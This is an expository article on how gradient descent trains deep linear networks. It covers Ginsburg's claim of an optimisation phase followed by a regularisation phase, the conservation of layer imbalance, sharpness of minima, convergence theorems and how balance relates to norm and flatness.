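# How Gradient Descent Trains Deep Linear Networks: A Loss-Decreasing Phase and a Regularisation Phase

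## Deep linear networks and the claim of two training phases

A deep linear network is a neural network with no nonlinear function between its layers. It multiplies an input by a series of weight matrices, so the whole network computes a single linear function, given by the product of those matrices. One matrix could compute the same function, but theorists study deep linear networks because training them by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, already produces much of the behaviour that makes ordinary networks hard to analyse. Some of this behaviour occurs after the network has fitted its data, when the weights can still change because many settings of them compute the same function. In *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, Ginsburg (2020) proposed that training has two phases. The weights first approach the set of settings that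 fit the data best. They then move along that set towards settings whose layers are equal in magnitude.

### From two numbers to several matrices

The smallest example has two layers, each a single number. Given an input x, the network returns w2·w1·x. If the right answer is always x, the network is correct whenever w1w2 = 1, as with the weights (1, 1), (2, ½), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1). With d such layers, a scalar network computes px, where p = w1⋯wd is the end-to-end product. All but one of the weights can take any nonzero value, and the remaining weight can then be chosen to give the required p.

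In the general case, the layers are matrices W1, …, Wd and their end-to-end product is the matrix W = Wd⋯W1. The redundancy is then much larger. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, simulated a five-layer network with 11 inputs, 4 outputs and 6 units in each hidden layer. It has 198 weights, but W has only 44 entries. Some of this redundancy arises because multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, describes "null directions" in the space of weights. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, depends on the weights only through W, so it cannot change along these directions.

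Deep linear networks attract theorists because the network's output is a linear function of its input but depends on a product of its weights, which makes the loss non-convex. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. In the two-number network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the loss is higher halfway between them, at (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. Cohen and Razin (2024) prove the general case in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A convex function would have its minimum there, so the loss can be convex only in the degenerate case where the zero function is already the best fit.

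Non-convexity gives deep linear networks some familiar features of deep learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the loss of a deep linear network can stay nearly level for a long time and then drop abruptly, much as it does in simulations of nonlinear networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, counted deep linear networks among the solvable models on which such a theory can build, as physicists built on the harmonic oscillator. Wendin and Altafini, however, leave open whether any findings about generalisation (performance on new data) in linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones.

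### Reducing regression to one formula

Ordinary regression with one input variable fits a line px + b to N pairs (x_i, y_i) by making the mean squared error small. Ginsburg first normalises the data. Shift x and y so that each has mean zero, rescale x so that the mean of x² is 1, and rescale y so that the mean of xy is 1, which is possible whenever x and y are correlated. Write v for the mean of y². Half the mean squared error then expands to

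½(p − 1)² + ½b² + ½(v − 1).

The last term is scatter around the line, which no choice of weights can remove. The offset b appears in no other term and has its minimum at zero. What remains is the loss of a scalar network,

L(w) = ½(w1⋯wd − 1)² = ½ε²,

where ε = p − 1 is the residual, the amount by which the end-to-end product misses its target. (Ginsburg leaves out the factor ½, which doubles every slope but moves no minimum.)

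### The two-layer case as a landscape

With two layers, the loss is a surface above the plane with axes w1 and w2. Its lowest points form the hyperbola w1w2 = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Each branch is a manifold of minima, meaning a connected set of weight settings that all reach the lowest loss. The only other point where the surface is level is the origin, which is a saddle. The loss falls from ½ at the origin to zero at (1, 1) along the line w1 = w2, but rises in both directions from the origin along the line w1 = −w2. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is global, so bad local minima are not the difficulty here.

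The gradient is the vector of slopes, one for each weight, which here is (εw2, εw1). At (2, 0.1) the product is 0.2, the residual is −0.8 and the gradient is (−0.08, −1.6). The slope is much steeper for the small weight because the large weight multiplies any change in it. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, one step moves the weights from (2, 0.1) to (2.008, 0.26), and the loss drops from 0.32 to about 0.11. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the path approaches a smooth curve that obeys dw/dt = −∇L. This limit is called gradient flow, and most exact results on linear networks are about it.

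The slopes are zero at every minimum, so telling minima apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the surface curves. For two layers its rows are (w2², 2p − 1) and (2p − 1, w1²). Its eigenvalues measure the curvature along its principal directions. At a minimum they are 0 along the hyperbola, where the loss does not change, and w1² + w2² straight across it. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and a minimum with low sharpness is called flat. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so a displacement of 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. A loss of 0.5 is the same as when both weights are zero. Minima further out along the hyperbola are sharper still, and none is flatter than (1, 1). Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression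 are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, prove that the minima of matrix networks with a single output can likewise be arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat.

Layer imbalance measures how unequal the layers are. For two scalar layers it is w1² − w2², and for d scalar layers Ginsburg takes the largest such difference between any two. For matrix layers, each pair of neighbouring layers has its own imbalance, the matrix W_k W_kᵀ − W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1}. A network is balanced when its imbalance is zero. In a balanced scalar network, all weights have the same magnitude, which must be 1 at a minimum of the loss.

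| Weights (w1, w2) | Product p | Loss | Gradient | Imbalance w1² − w2² | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the saddle | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 and 1 |
| (2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.32 | (−0.08, −1.6) | 3.99 | −0.08 and 4.09 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 3.75 | 0 and 4.25 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 99.99 | 0 and 100.01 |

In the last three rows, sharpness rises with imbalance, and Ginsburg's claim relies on this link. In *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, published the same year, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) found a version of the link for matrices, where the flattest minima correspond to nearly balanced networks.

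### What Ginsburg claimed

Ginsburg, who worked at the chip company NVIDIA, posted the paper in July 2020. He uses Saxe and colleagues' method of writing down the equations of motion for the weights and following the trajectory. The paper is about regularisation, meaning anything added to training that favours some solutions over others. The claim covers weight decay, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It also covers noise augmentation, which multiplies each input by one plus a small random number. Continuous dropout and drop-connect multiply a layer's output or a weight, respectively, by the same kind of random factor, and Ginsburg treats them with the same equation. The claim also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a random minibatch of the data instead of all of it.

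For each of these methods, training is supposed to have two phases. In the loss-decreasing phase, which Ginsburg calls the optimisation phase, the loss falls steadily while the weights approach the manifold of minima. In the regularisation phase, the weights stay close to the manifold and move along it towards its flat part, and layer imbalance falls. The second phase begins when the weights enter a band around the manifold. Outside the band, the loss ½(p − 1)² always decreases, but inside it the penalty or the noise can outweigh the gradient, so the loss may rise or fall. Stronger weight decay, stronger noise or a smaller minibatch widens the band.

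The derivations for weight decay and noise differ more than the abstract suggests when it describes the two as behaving "in a similar way". Weight decay shrinks the imbalance from the start of training, in both phases, so only the behaviour of the loss separates the two phases. Noise does not shrink the imbalance in continuous time. The weights jitter across the manifold without making progress along it, and the second phase appears only when the steps have a finite size. Even then, Ginsburg mostly proves that the imbalance decreases when the step size adapts to the current weights. Showing that it decreases all the way to zero needs further assumptions.

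All of the proofs concern scalar layers. Ginsburg chose them to separate the effects of depth from those of over-parameterisation (having more weights than the task requires), although even a scalar network uses d weights to represent one number. The restriction matters less the more closely a matrix network resembles a collection of scalar ones. Saxe and colleagues showed that a two-layer matrix network splits exactly into independent pairs of numbers a and b if the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal variance, and the initial layers line up with each other and with the data in the right way. Each pair has a loss proportional to (s − ab)², where s is the strength of one pattern in the data. From other starting points, the pairs interact. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a text on signal recovery and deep learning, attributes the added difficulty to matrix multiplication not being commutative.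 Training then generally changes the directions on which the layers act as well as the strengths, and Ginsburg's theorems do not cover this case.

The evidence consists of these derivations and a figure with three illustrative trajectories in the plane of w1 and w2. Under plain gradient flow, the trajectory follows a hyperbola and ends at the curve of minima. With weight decay or noise augmentation, the trajectory reaches the curve and then follows it towards the balanced point. Ginsburg reports no experiment on a dataset.

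The paper also does not establish that the second phase improves what the network has learned. Ginsburg sets aside the question of how flatness relates to generalisation, citing an objection by Dinh and colleagues that a flat and a sharp minimum that compute the same function must perform equally well on new data. The objection is decisive for a scalar network, where every minimum computes the same line. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) changes no prediction, though it does make training steadier, because the loss can change abruptly near a very small weight. Yet Ginsburg later discusses others' observation that large-batch training reaches sharper solutions that generalise worse, and says that this "directly follows" from the theorem on stochastic gradient descent. The theorem concerns only sharpness, so it cannot explain the worse generalisation. In some matrix networks, moving among the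 minima can change the function itself. Menon points out that in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a table from some of its entries, many different end-to-end matrices fit the known entries equally well.

### What could move the weights along the manifold

Every component of the gradient contains the residual as a factor, and the residual is zero on the manifold of minima, so gradient flow stops where it reaches the manifold. Starting from (2, 0.1), it keeps the imbalance at 3.99 and converges to a point near (2.06, 0.49). The sharpness there is about 4.5, more than twice that at (1, 1). A path of zero loss connects the two points, but the gradient is zero along it, so a second phase, if there is one, must be driven by something other than the gradient of the loss.

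Weight decay is the most direct candidate, because it still pulls the weights towards zero at a minimum. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves for a broad class of losses that, when the decay strength λ is very small, the weights first follow gradient flow to the manifold and then, after a time of order 1/λ, drift along it towards smaller norm.

Finite steps also reduce the imbalance, even when they are small and free of noise. The single step from (2, 0.1) computed above lowers it from 3.99 to 3.96. This effect fades as the residual shrinks.

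Large steps work differently. Gradient descent generally cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds the stability threshold 2/η, so it oscillates across the valley. Simon and colleagues explain that this oscillation can push the weights towards flatter regions.

Random noise in the gradient is the least obvious candidate because it averages to zero, but it can cause a slow, steady drift along the manifold. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), building on work by Blanc and colleagues, showed that fast jitter across the manifold can produce this drift. The drift becomes appreciable after on the order of 1/η² steps, provided that the noise does not vanish at the minimum.

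## The first phase: the loss falls while layer imbalance stays fixed

Under gradient flow, the layer imbalance keeps its starting value while the weights change and the loss falls. This conservation law determines where the weights reach the manifold of minima, and so how much imbalance remains for weight decay, finite steps or noise to remove.

### The scalar equations

For scalar layers, the slope of the loss ½(p − 1)² with respect to w_i is the residual times the product of all the other weights, which equals p/w_i when w_i is not zero. Gradient flow moves each weight against its slope:

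dw_i/dt = −εp/w_i.

The loss changes at a rate equal to the sum, over the layers, of slope times velocity. Each velocity is minus the slope, so

dL/dt = −Σ(εp/w_i)² = −2L p² Σ1/w_i².

The right-hand side is never positive, so the loss falls wherever the gradient is not zero. The factor p² Σ1/w_i² sets how fast it falls. In a two-layer network, this factor equals w1² + w2².

Multiplying the velocity of w_i by 2w_i gives the rate of change of its square:

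d(w_i²)/dt = −2εp.

The right-hand side no longer depends on i, so the squares of all the weights change by the same amount, and the difference w_i² − w_j² stays constant for every pair of layers. This means only the weight that started with the smallest magnitude can change sign, because a weight passing through zero has the smallest square in the network at that moment.

### From (2, 0.1) to the manifold

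The landing point from (2, 0.1) must keep the imbalance of 3.99 and also satisfy w1w2 = 1. Writing a for w1², so that w2² = 1/a, turns the two conditions into

a² − 3.99a − 1 = 0,

whose positive root is a ≈ 4.227. The flow therefore lands at w1 ≈ 2.056 and w2 ≈ 0.486. The point (−2.056, −0.486) satisfies the same two conditions, but the flow cannot reach it, because w1² always exceeds w2² by 3.99 and so w1 can never pass through zero.

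The conservation law also gives the timing. If D is the imbalance of a two-layer network, then w1² + w2² = √(D² + 4p²), and the equation for the product no longer involves the separate weights:

dp/dt = (1 − p)√(D² + 4p²).

For D = 3.99, the square root rises only from 4.01 at the start to 4.46 at the landing point, where it equals the sharpness. The residual therefore shrinks almost exponentially.

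| Time | w1 | w2 | Product p | Loss | w1² − w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.99 |
| 0.12 | 2.013 | 0.248 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 3.99 |
| 0.33 | 2.036 | 0.393 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.99 |
| 1.01 | 2.055 | 0.482 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 3.99 |
| Limit | 2.056 | 0.486 | 1 | 0 | 3.99 |

The small weight grows by 0.386 and the large one by 0.056, but their squares both grow by 0.227.

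### The same law for matrices

For matrix layers, let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the end-to-end product W. By the chain rule, the gradient for layer k is

∂L/∂W_k = (W_d⋯W_{k+1})ᵀ G (W_{k−1}⋯W_1)ᵀ.

The conservation law takes two more steps, which Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, set out in a few lines. Multiply the gradient for layer k on the right by W_kᵀ, and the gradient for layer k+1 on the left by W_{k+1}ᵀ. Both operations produce the same matrix:

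M = (W_d⋯W_{k+1})ᵀ G (W_k⋯W_1)ᵀ.

Under gradient flow, the product rule then shows that W_k W_kᵀ and W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1} both change at the rate −(M + Mᵀ). Their difference, the layer imbalance, is therefore constant. Taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) shows that the difference between the sums of squared entries of two layers is also constant, much as in the scalar case. The proof assumes only that the loss is differentiable and depends on the weights through W, so the law holds for any data and any such loss.

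The law comes from the freedom to rescale adjacent layers. In the two-number network, multiplying w1 by 1 + s and dividing w2 by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. For small s this moves the weights in the direction (w1, −w2). The loss does not change in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it, and so is the velocity of gradient flow:

w1·dw1/dt − w2·dw2/dt = 0.

The left-hand side is half the rate of change of w1² − w2². For matrices, the corresponding move multiplies W_k on the left by I + sS and W_{k+1} on the right by its inverse. Each symmetric matrix S yields one conserved number, so a hidden layer with n units has up to n(n + 1)/2 of them, the count that Wendin and Altafini give. Their five-layer network with 198 weights has up to 84 conserved numbers.

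Rescaling leaves the function unchanged but can change the course of training. Wendin and Altafini show that rotating a hidden layer's coordinates maps each gradient flow trajectory to another, but that a general change of coordinates does not. For example, the starting points (2, 0.1) and (0.447, 0.447) both have the product 0.2, but only the second leads to (1, 1).

### How the start sets the pace

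The balanced start is also slower. With D = 0, the equation for the product becomes dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), and p takes about 3.0 units of time to rise from 0.2 to 0.99, compared with 1.01 for the unbalanced start. In the two-layer scalar network, a larger imbalance raises the speed at every value of p. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for matrices. In gradient descent with one fixed small step size, training sped up as the initial imbalance grew, and the balanced start was the slowest.

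This advantage may not hold in practice, where people often choose a step size close to the largest that still converges. The same paper leaves open how imbalance affects that choice. In the scalar case, the speed factor near a minimum equals the sharpness, so a more unbalanced network moves faster per unit of time but must take proportionally smaller steps to remain stable.

Exact balance can even prevent convergence. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives an example in which two weights start with equal size and opposite sign, after the sign of the target is reversed to match the loss used here. Neither weight can pass through zero without the other, so the network moves into the saddle at the origin and stays there. If the weights are slightly imbalanced, the smaller one can change sign, and the flow then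 reaches the manifold.

Small, nearly balanced weights have a second effect in matrix networks, where there is more than one thing to learn. A matrix stretches its inputs by certain factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. In the special case that Saxe and colleagues solved, the product m = ab of each pair of numbers has to grow to one singular value s of the target. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, restate the equation for a balanced pair as dm/dt = 2m(s − m). Its solution is the logistic curve

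m(t) = s / (1 + (s/m(0) − 1)e^(−2st)).

The product reaches half of its target at time ln(s/m(0) − 1)/(2s). If every product starts at 0.001, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 reach the halfway mark at times 1.3, 3.5 and 6.2. Starting at one millionth delays these times to 2.5, 6.9 and 13.1. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the target takes about 2.2/s from any start below a tenth of the target, so shrinking the initial weights delays each climb without slowing it. The loss then falls in steps, with the largest singular value learned first.

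Depth lengthens the waits much more. In a balanced scalar network far below its target, each weight obeys dw/dt ≈ w^(d−1). A weight takes about 4 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 with two layers, 98 with three and 5,000 with four. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, prove the same pattern for matrix networks with one output. Let s now denote the scale of the initial weights. The time to leave the neighbourhood of the origin grows like log(1/s) for two layers and like s^(−(d−2)) for three or more.

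Their paper also makes precise when a network is balanced enough for its imbalance not to affect the speed. Let σ be the d-th root of the length of W, which is the typical size of a layer in a balanced network. If the imbalance is small compared with σ², W moves as though its gradient were multiplied by

σ^(2(d−1)) (I + (d − 1)P),

where P is the projection onto the current direction of W. Growth along that direction is d times as fast as movement across it, and the whole speed increases with the size of W. The relative error is of the order of the imbalance divided by σ². At (2, 0.1) that ratio is about 20, and the formula fails accordingly, giving a speed of 0.4 where the true value is 4.01.

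Depth can speed up training once a nearly balanced network has left the origin. Watanabe and colleagues study regression tasks on which the loss of a single-layer network falls as t^(−α), where a low α means that much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs vary little. For α below 1, a network of depth d raises the exponent to αd/(1 + α(d − 1)), because W keeps growing throughout training and this keeps increasing the speed. With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.57 for two layers and 0.73 for four. For α above 1, W stops growing and extra layers leave the exponent unchanged. Time here is counted from the escape from the origin, which happens later in deeper networks.

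### From saddle to saddle

The flat parts of the staircase correspond to saddles. When a network has learned its first few singular values and the remaining products are still close to zero, the gradient nearly vanishes even though the loss can still fall further. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, by Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), describes this pattern for random initialisation, without assuming that the layers line up with the data.

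They first analyse where a random starting point lies, drawing every weight from a normal distribution with variance n^(−γ), where n is the width of the hidden layers, and letting n grow. If γ is below 1, the starting point is very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. If γ is above 1, it is close to a saddle, and its distance to the nearest minimum no longer shrinks with width. In experiments with four-layer networks, the plateaus disappeared at large widths when γ was below 1 and became longer with width when γ was above 1. Wendin and Altafini describe the same contrast in terms of singular values, with a network that starts far from the origin learning all of them at once and converging faster.

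Jacot and colleagues then fix the width and let the initial weights shrink towards zero. They prove that the flow leaves the origin along a path on which every layer has rank one, so the wide network behaves like one with a single unit in each hidden layer. This path leads to a critical point where W has rank one, which is either a global minimum or a saddle. The proof requires the gradient at the origin to have a unique largest singular value. It covers almost every initialisation for networks of up to three layers. For deeper networks, they prove the result only with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck.

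The rest of the path, in which the rank rises from one saddle to the next, is their conjecture. A proof would have to show that the flow does not approach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction. It would also have to handle saddles of a different shape, because at the rank-one saddle the loss already curves upwards in some directions. The experimental support is good. A four-layer network of width 100, trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, went through three plateaus, at the origin and at two later saddles.

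Proofs of the whole sequence exist for simpler networks. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists proofs for diagonal linear networks, whose layers act on each coordinate separately, and for two-layer networks under assumptions about the data. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives exact switching times in the limit of small initial weights. If time is measured in units of log(1/ρ), where ρ sets the initial scale, the network moves from one saddle to the next at times 1/(2σ_i), where σ_i is the i-th singular value. The logistic formula above gives the same times. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) called the full sequence an open problem.

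The first phase can thus determine more than the imbalance. In matrix completion, it can also affect which end-to-end matrix the network finds among those that fit the observed entries. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. Large initial weights led to solutions of almost full rank, whose error on the missing entries was no lower than from predicting zero everywhere. With small initial weights, the error came close to zero. This difference did not require a second phase.

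### What holds for finite steps

In gradient descent the loss does not have to fall. One step in a two-layer scalar network multiplies the residual by

1 − η(w1² + w2²) + η²εp.

Near the minimum (10, 0.1), a step size of 0.1 makes this factor about −9, so the loss grows 81-fold. Ginsburg points out that every fixed step size fails in this way somewhere, and lets the step size depend on the weights instead:

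η = 1/(2Σ1/w_i²).

This gives 0.25 at (1, 1), 0.11 at the landing point (2.056, 0.486) and 0.005 at (10, 0.1). He proves that if |p − 1| < ½, each step multiplies the residual by a factor between −4/5 and 59/64. The loss therefore falls by at least 15% per step and converges to zero, for any depth and any layer imbalance.

The condition |p − 1| < ½ restricts the theorem to the last stretch of the first phase. The start (2, 0.1) violates it, since the residual there is −0.8, and the theorem applies only once w2 has grown to about a quarter. It therefore doesn't cover the difficult part near the saddle.

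Shamir proves that if d scalar weights are drawn independently with mean zero and variance one, as a standard initialisation prescribes, the number of steps to convergence grows exponentially with depth, with overwhelming probability. The product of the weights is typically tiny at the start (a few millionths for 20 normally distributed weights), and so are all the slopes. Starting every weight close to 1 does not help if the target is negative. The conservation law keeps the squares of the weights nearly equal, so the weights shrink together, their product becomes tiny, and it takes many steps for one of them to become negative. In experiments with 25 × 25 matrices, Shamir found that the exponential slowdown can also occur in matrix networks.

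Convergence theorems for matrix networks therefore have to restrict the start or promise less. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, restrict the start. They consider the loss ½‖W − Φ‖², where Φ is the target matrix and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. No hidden layer may be narrower than both the input and the output. The initial layers must be approximately balanced, and for some c > 0 the initial product must satisfy

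‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. Under this last condition, every matrix closer to the target than the start has all its singular values above c, so a falling loss keeps the network away from the saddles where W loses rank. Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step then reduces the loss exponentially. Arora and colleagues also give examples of failure when either condition on the start is violated.

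For a scalar network with target 1, the distance condition only requires p to lie between c and 2 − c, which is wider than Ginsburg's range and admits the product 0.2 with c = 0.2. The balance condition is far stricter. With two layers, it allows an imbalance of about 0.00002, whereas the weights (2, 0.1) have an imbalance of 3.99. The constants are also very conservative. From the balanced start with product 0.2, the theorem permits a step size of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and guarantees a hundredfold drop in the loss after some 140 million steps. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent achieves this in 19 steps. The theorem is valuable because it establishes exponential convergence at any depth, but its constants are no guide to how long training takes.

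Arora and colleagues also estimate how often random starts meet their conditions. Small random weights are nearly balanced with high probability. For a network with one output, they also meet the distance condition with probability close to one half, but then c is likely to be tiny and the guaranteed rate poor. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also covers small starts, by extending a convergence proof for gradient flow to gradient descent. The proof requires approximately balanced layers and a nonzero initial product that has norm at most 0.1 and does not point exactly away from the target.

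Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, place no such restriction on the starting weights but prove a weaker result. They show that gradient descent converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the step size is below a bound that depends on the starting weights. For two layers, this point is a global minimum from almost every start. For three or more, they can show only that the product of the weight matrices has the lowest loss of any matrix of some rank k, which could be lower than the rank of the target. The obstacle is a type of saddle that Cohen and Razin identify at the origin of every network with three or more layers, apart from degenerate cases. With three scalar layers, the loss near the origin is about ½ − w1w2w3. All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the standard argument that gradient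 descent avoids saddles does not apply, because it relies on downward curvature.

Gradient descent does not keep the imbalance exactly constant, and Beneventano and Woodworth have proved a rate at which small steps reduce it. In place of the conservation law, Nguegnang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the imbalance stays below a fixed bound if the steps are small enough. Without such a bound, one layer could grow without limit while another shrank, even though their product stayed moderate.

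### Starts and losses that leave no second phase

If the layers start balanced, a later phase has no imbalance to remove. Networks are commonly started from small random weights, which comes close to this case. From (0.02, 0.01), where the imbalance is 0.0003, gradient flow ends within 0.0001 of (1, 1). Jacot and colleagues note that every path in their small-weight limit is exactly balanced, although at any positive initial scale the layers almost surely are not. Ginsburg observes that a scalar network starting near the origin ends at a flat minimum without regularisation. The decline in imbalance he describes therefore matters mainly for networks that start with large weights or with layers of very different sizes.

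In classification, there may be no manifold to reach. Suppose each input belongs to one of two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yWx)), averaged over the data. If some linear function classifies every example correctly (the data are linearly separable), scaling that function up always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it at finite weights. Ji and Telgarsky prove that gradient flow then drives the loss to zero and the norm of every layer to infinity, provided that the initial weights are not a critical point and their loss is no higher than that of predicting zero for every input. They obtain similar results for gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes.

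The conservation law still holds here, but the fixed difference between the layers' squared norms matters less as the norms grow, so the ratio of any two layers' norms tends to 1. Ji and Telgarsky show that the layers also line up: each approaches a matrix of rank one, up to scale, whose output direction matches the input direction of the next. An example is a two-layer scalar network with a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, started again from (2, 0.1). When the product of the weights reaches 1, they are (2.056, 0.486), as before, and the first is more than four times the second. Here, however, the flow continues, and by the time the product is 10, after roughly 1,200 units of time, the weights are about (3.49, 2.86), while the difference between their squares is still 3.99.

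## How layer balance relates to norm and flatness at a minimum

Once the weights reach the manifold of minima, a second phase can only change which minimum they occupy. Ginsburg treats balanced minima and flat minima as the same, whereas weight decay penalises the norm of the weights. In a two-layer scalar network, imbalance, sharpness and norm are interchangeable. With more layers, or with matrices, one can fall while another stays constant or rises, so it matters which one a given mechanism reduces.

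### The sharpness of a scalar minimum

The slope of the loss with respect to w_i is εp/w_i. Differentiating again, with respect to a different weight w_j, gives

∂²L/∂w_i∂w_j = p²/(w_i w_j) + εp/(w_i w_j).

When i = j only the first term appears. At a minimum the residual is zero and p = 1, so the second term vanishes and every entry of the Hessian is 1/(w_i w_j). This matrix is zzᵀ, where z is the column vector (1/w1, …, 1/wd). It multiplies z by ‖z‖² and sends every vector perpendicular to z to zero. The only nonzero eigenvalue, and therefore the sharpness, is

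Σ1/w_i².

The other d − 1 eigenvalues belong to directions along the manifold. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the same formula, except that their eigenvalue is twice as large because their loss omits the factor ½. Ginsburg also omits the ½ but does not double the eigenvalue. This error does not affect which minimum is flattest, but it would give the wrong stability threshold.

The balanced minima are the flattest, with sharpness d. At any minimum, the numbers 1/w_i² multiply to 1/p² = 1, so by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means their average is at least 1. The sharpness is their sum, so it is at least d, with equality only when every weight has magnitude 1. There are 2^(d−1) balanced minima, one for each choice of signs with a positive product, and each lies on its own branch of the manifold. Because the lowest sharpness grows with depth, the largest workable step size shrinks.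 With 20 layers, gradient descent generally cannot settle at any minimum if η exceeds 0.1.

For two layers, the formula reduces to the earlier w1² + w2², which is also the squared norm of the weights. With p = 1, the imbalance D fixes both:

sharpness = ‖w‖² = √(D² + 4).

From the landing point of the running example, a second phase that removed all the imbalance would cut both from 4.46 to 2.

Researchers often compare two minima by plotting the loss along the straight line between them, but this plot can easily hide a difference in sharpness. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that in a two-layer scalar network, the loss along the line from a flattest minimum to any other minimum on the same branch has equal curvature at both ends. Between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), that curvature is 0.80 at both ends, although the sharpness is 2 at the first minimum and 100 at the second.

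With three layers, norm and sharpness already come apart:

| Weights | Squared norm | Sharpness | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (10, 0.316, 0.316) | 100.2 | 20.0 | 99.9 |
| (3.162, 3.162, 0.1) | 20.0 | 100.2 | 10.0 |

The norm depends mostly on the largest weight and the sharpness on the smallest. The second network has ten times the imbalance of the third but only a fifth of its sharpness. Ginsburg's rule that minima with low imbalance are flat and those with high imbalance are sharp therefore doesn't always order minima correctly when there are three or more layers. It still holds at the extremes, because an imbalance close to zero forces the sharpness close to d, and the sharpness must grow without limit if the imbalance does.

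### For matrices, balance means smallest norm

The link between balance and norm also holds for matrices. Lindsey and Menon (2025) prove in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* that, among all factorisations of a full-rank square matrix W into d square layers, those with the smallest total squared norm are exactly the balanced ones.

The two-layer case shows why. Any two factorisations of W differ by an invertible matrix A, which multiplies W1 on the left while its inverse multiplies W2 on the right. Every invertible A is a symmetric stretch followed by a rotation or reflection, and the latter does not change the norm. That leaves the stretches, which have the form e^(sS) for a symmetric matrix S. Along such a path the total squared norm is

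‖e^(sS)W1‖² + ‖W2e^(−sS)‖².

Replacing W1 with e^{sS}W1 and W2 with W2e^{−sS}, where S is any symmetric matrix, leaves the product W2W1 unchanged. In coordinates that make S diagonal, the squared norm of the weights is a sum of exponentials in s with non-negative coefficients, so it is convex, and any point where its slope is zero is a minimum. The slope at s = 0 is twice the trace of S(W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2), which is zero for every S exactly when the layer imbalance, W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2, is zero. A balanced factorisation therefore has the smallest norm of any with the same product, and if a factorisation is unbalanced, its norm can always be reduced without changing the product.

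Lindsey and Menon derive the result for any depth from the Kempf–Ness theorem, which characterises the points of minimal norm when a group of transformations acts on a space. They note that the rank condition can be relaxed. They also regard the theorem as a form of Occam's razor, because a balanced factorisation contains only W and an arbitrary choice of rotations. Each layer of a balanced factorisation has singular values σ_i^(1/d), where the σ_i are the singular values of W. For two layers, the smallest possible squared norm is 2Σσ_i.

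### The flattest matrices need less balance

Take a two-layer network with the loss ½‖W2W1 − Φ‖², where Φ is the target matrix. At a minimum, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of the two layers' largest singular values. The product of these values is at least σ1, the largest singular value of Φ, because the largest singular value of a matrix product is at most the product of its factors' largest singular values. By the same inequality of means as before, the sharpness is at least 2σ1, with equality exactly when both layers have √σ1 as their largest singular value. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, derives this criterion from a broader definition of flatness, based on how much the loss can vary near a point. He concludes that balanced minima are flat but that flat minima need not be balanced.

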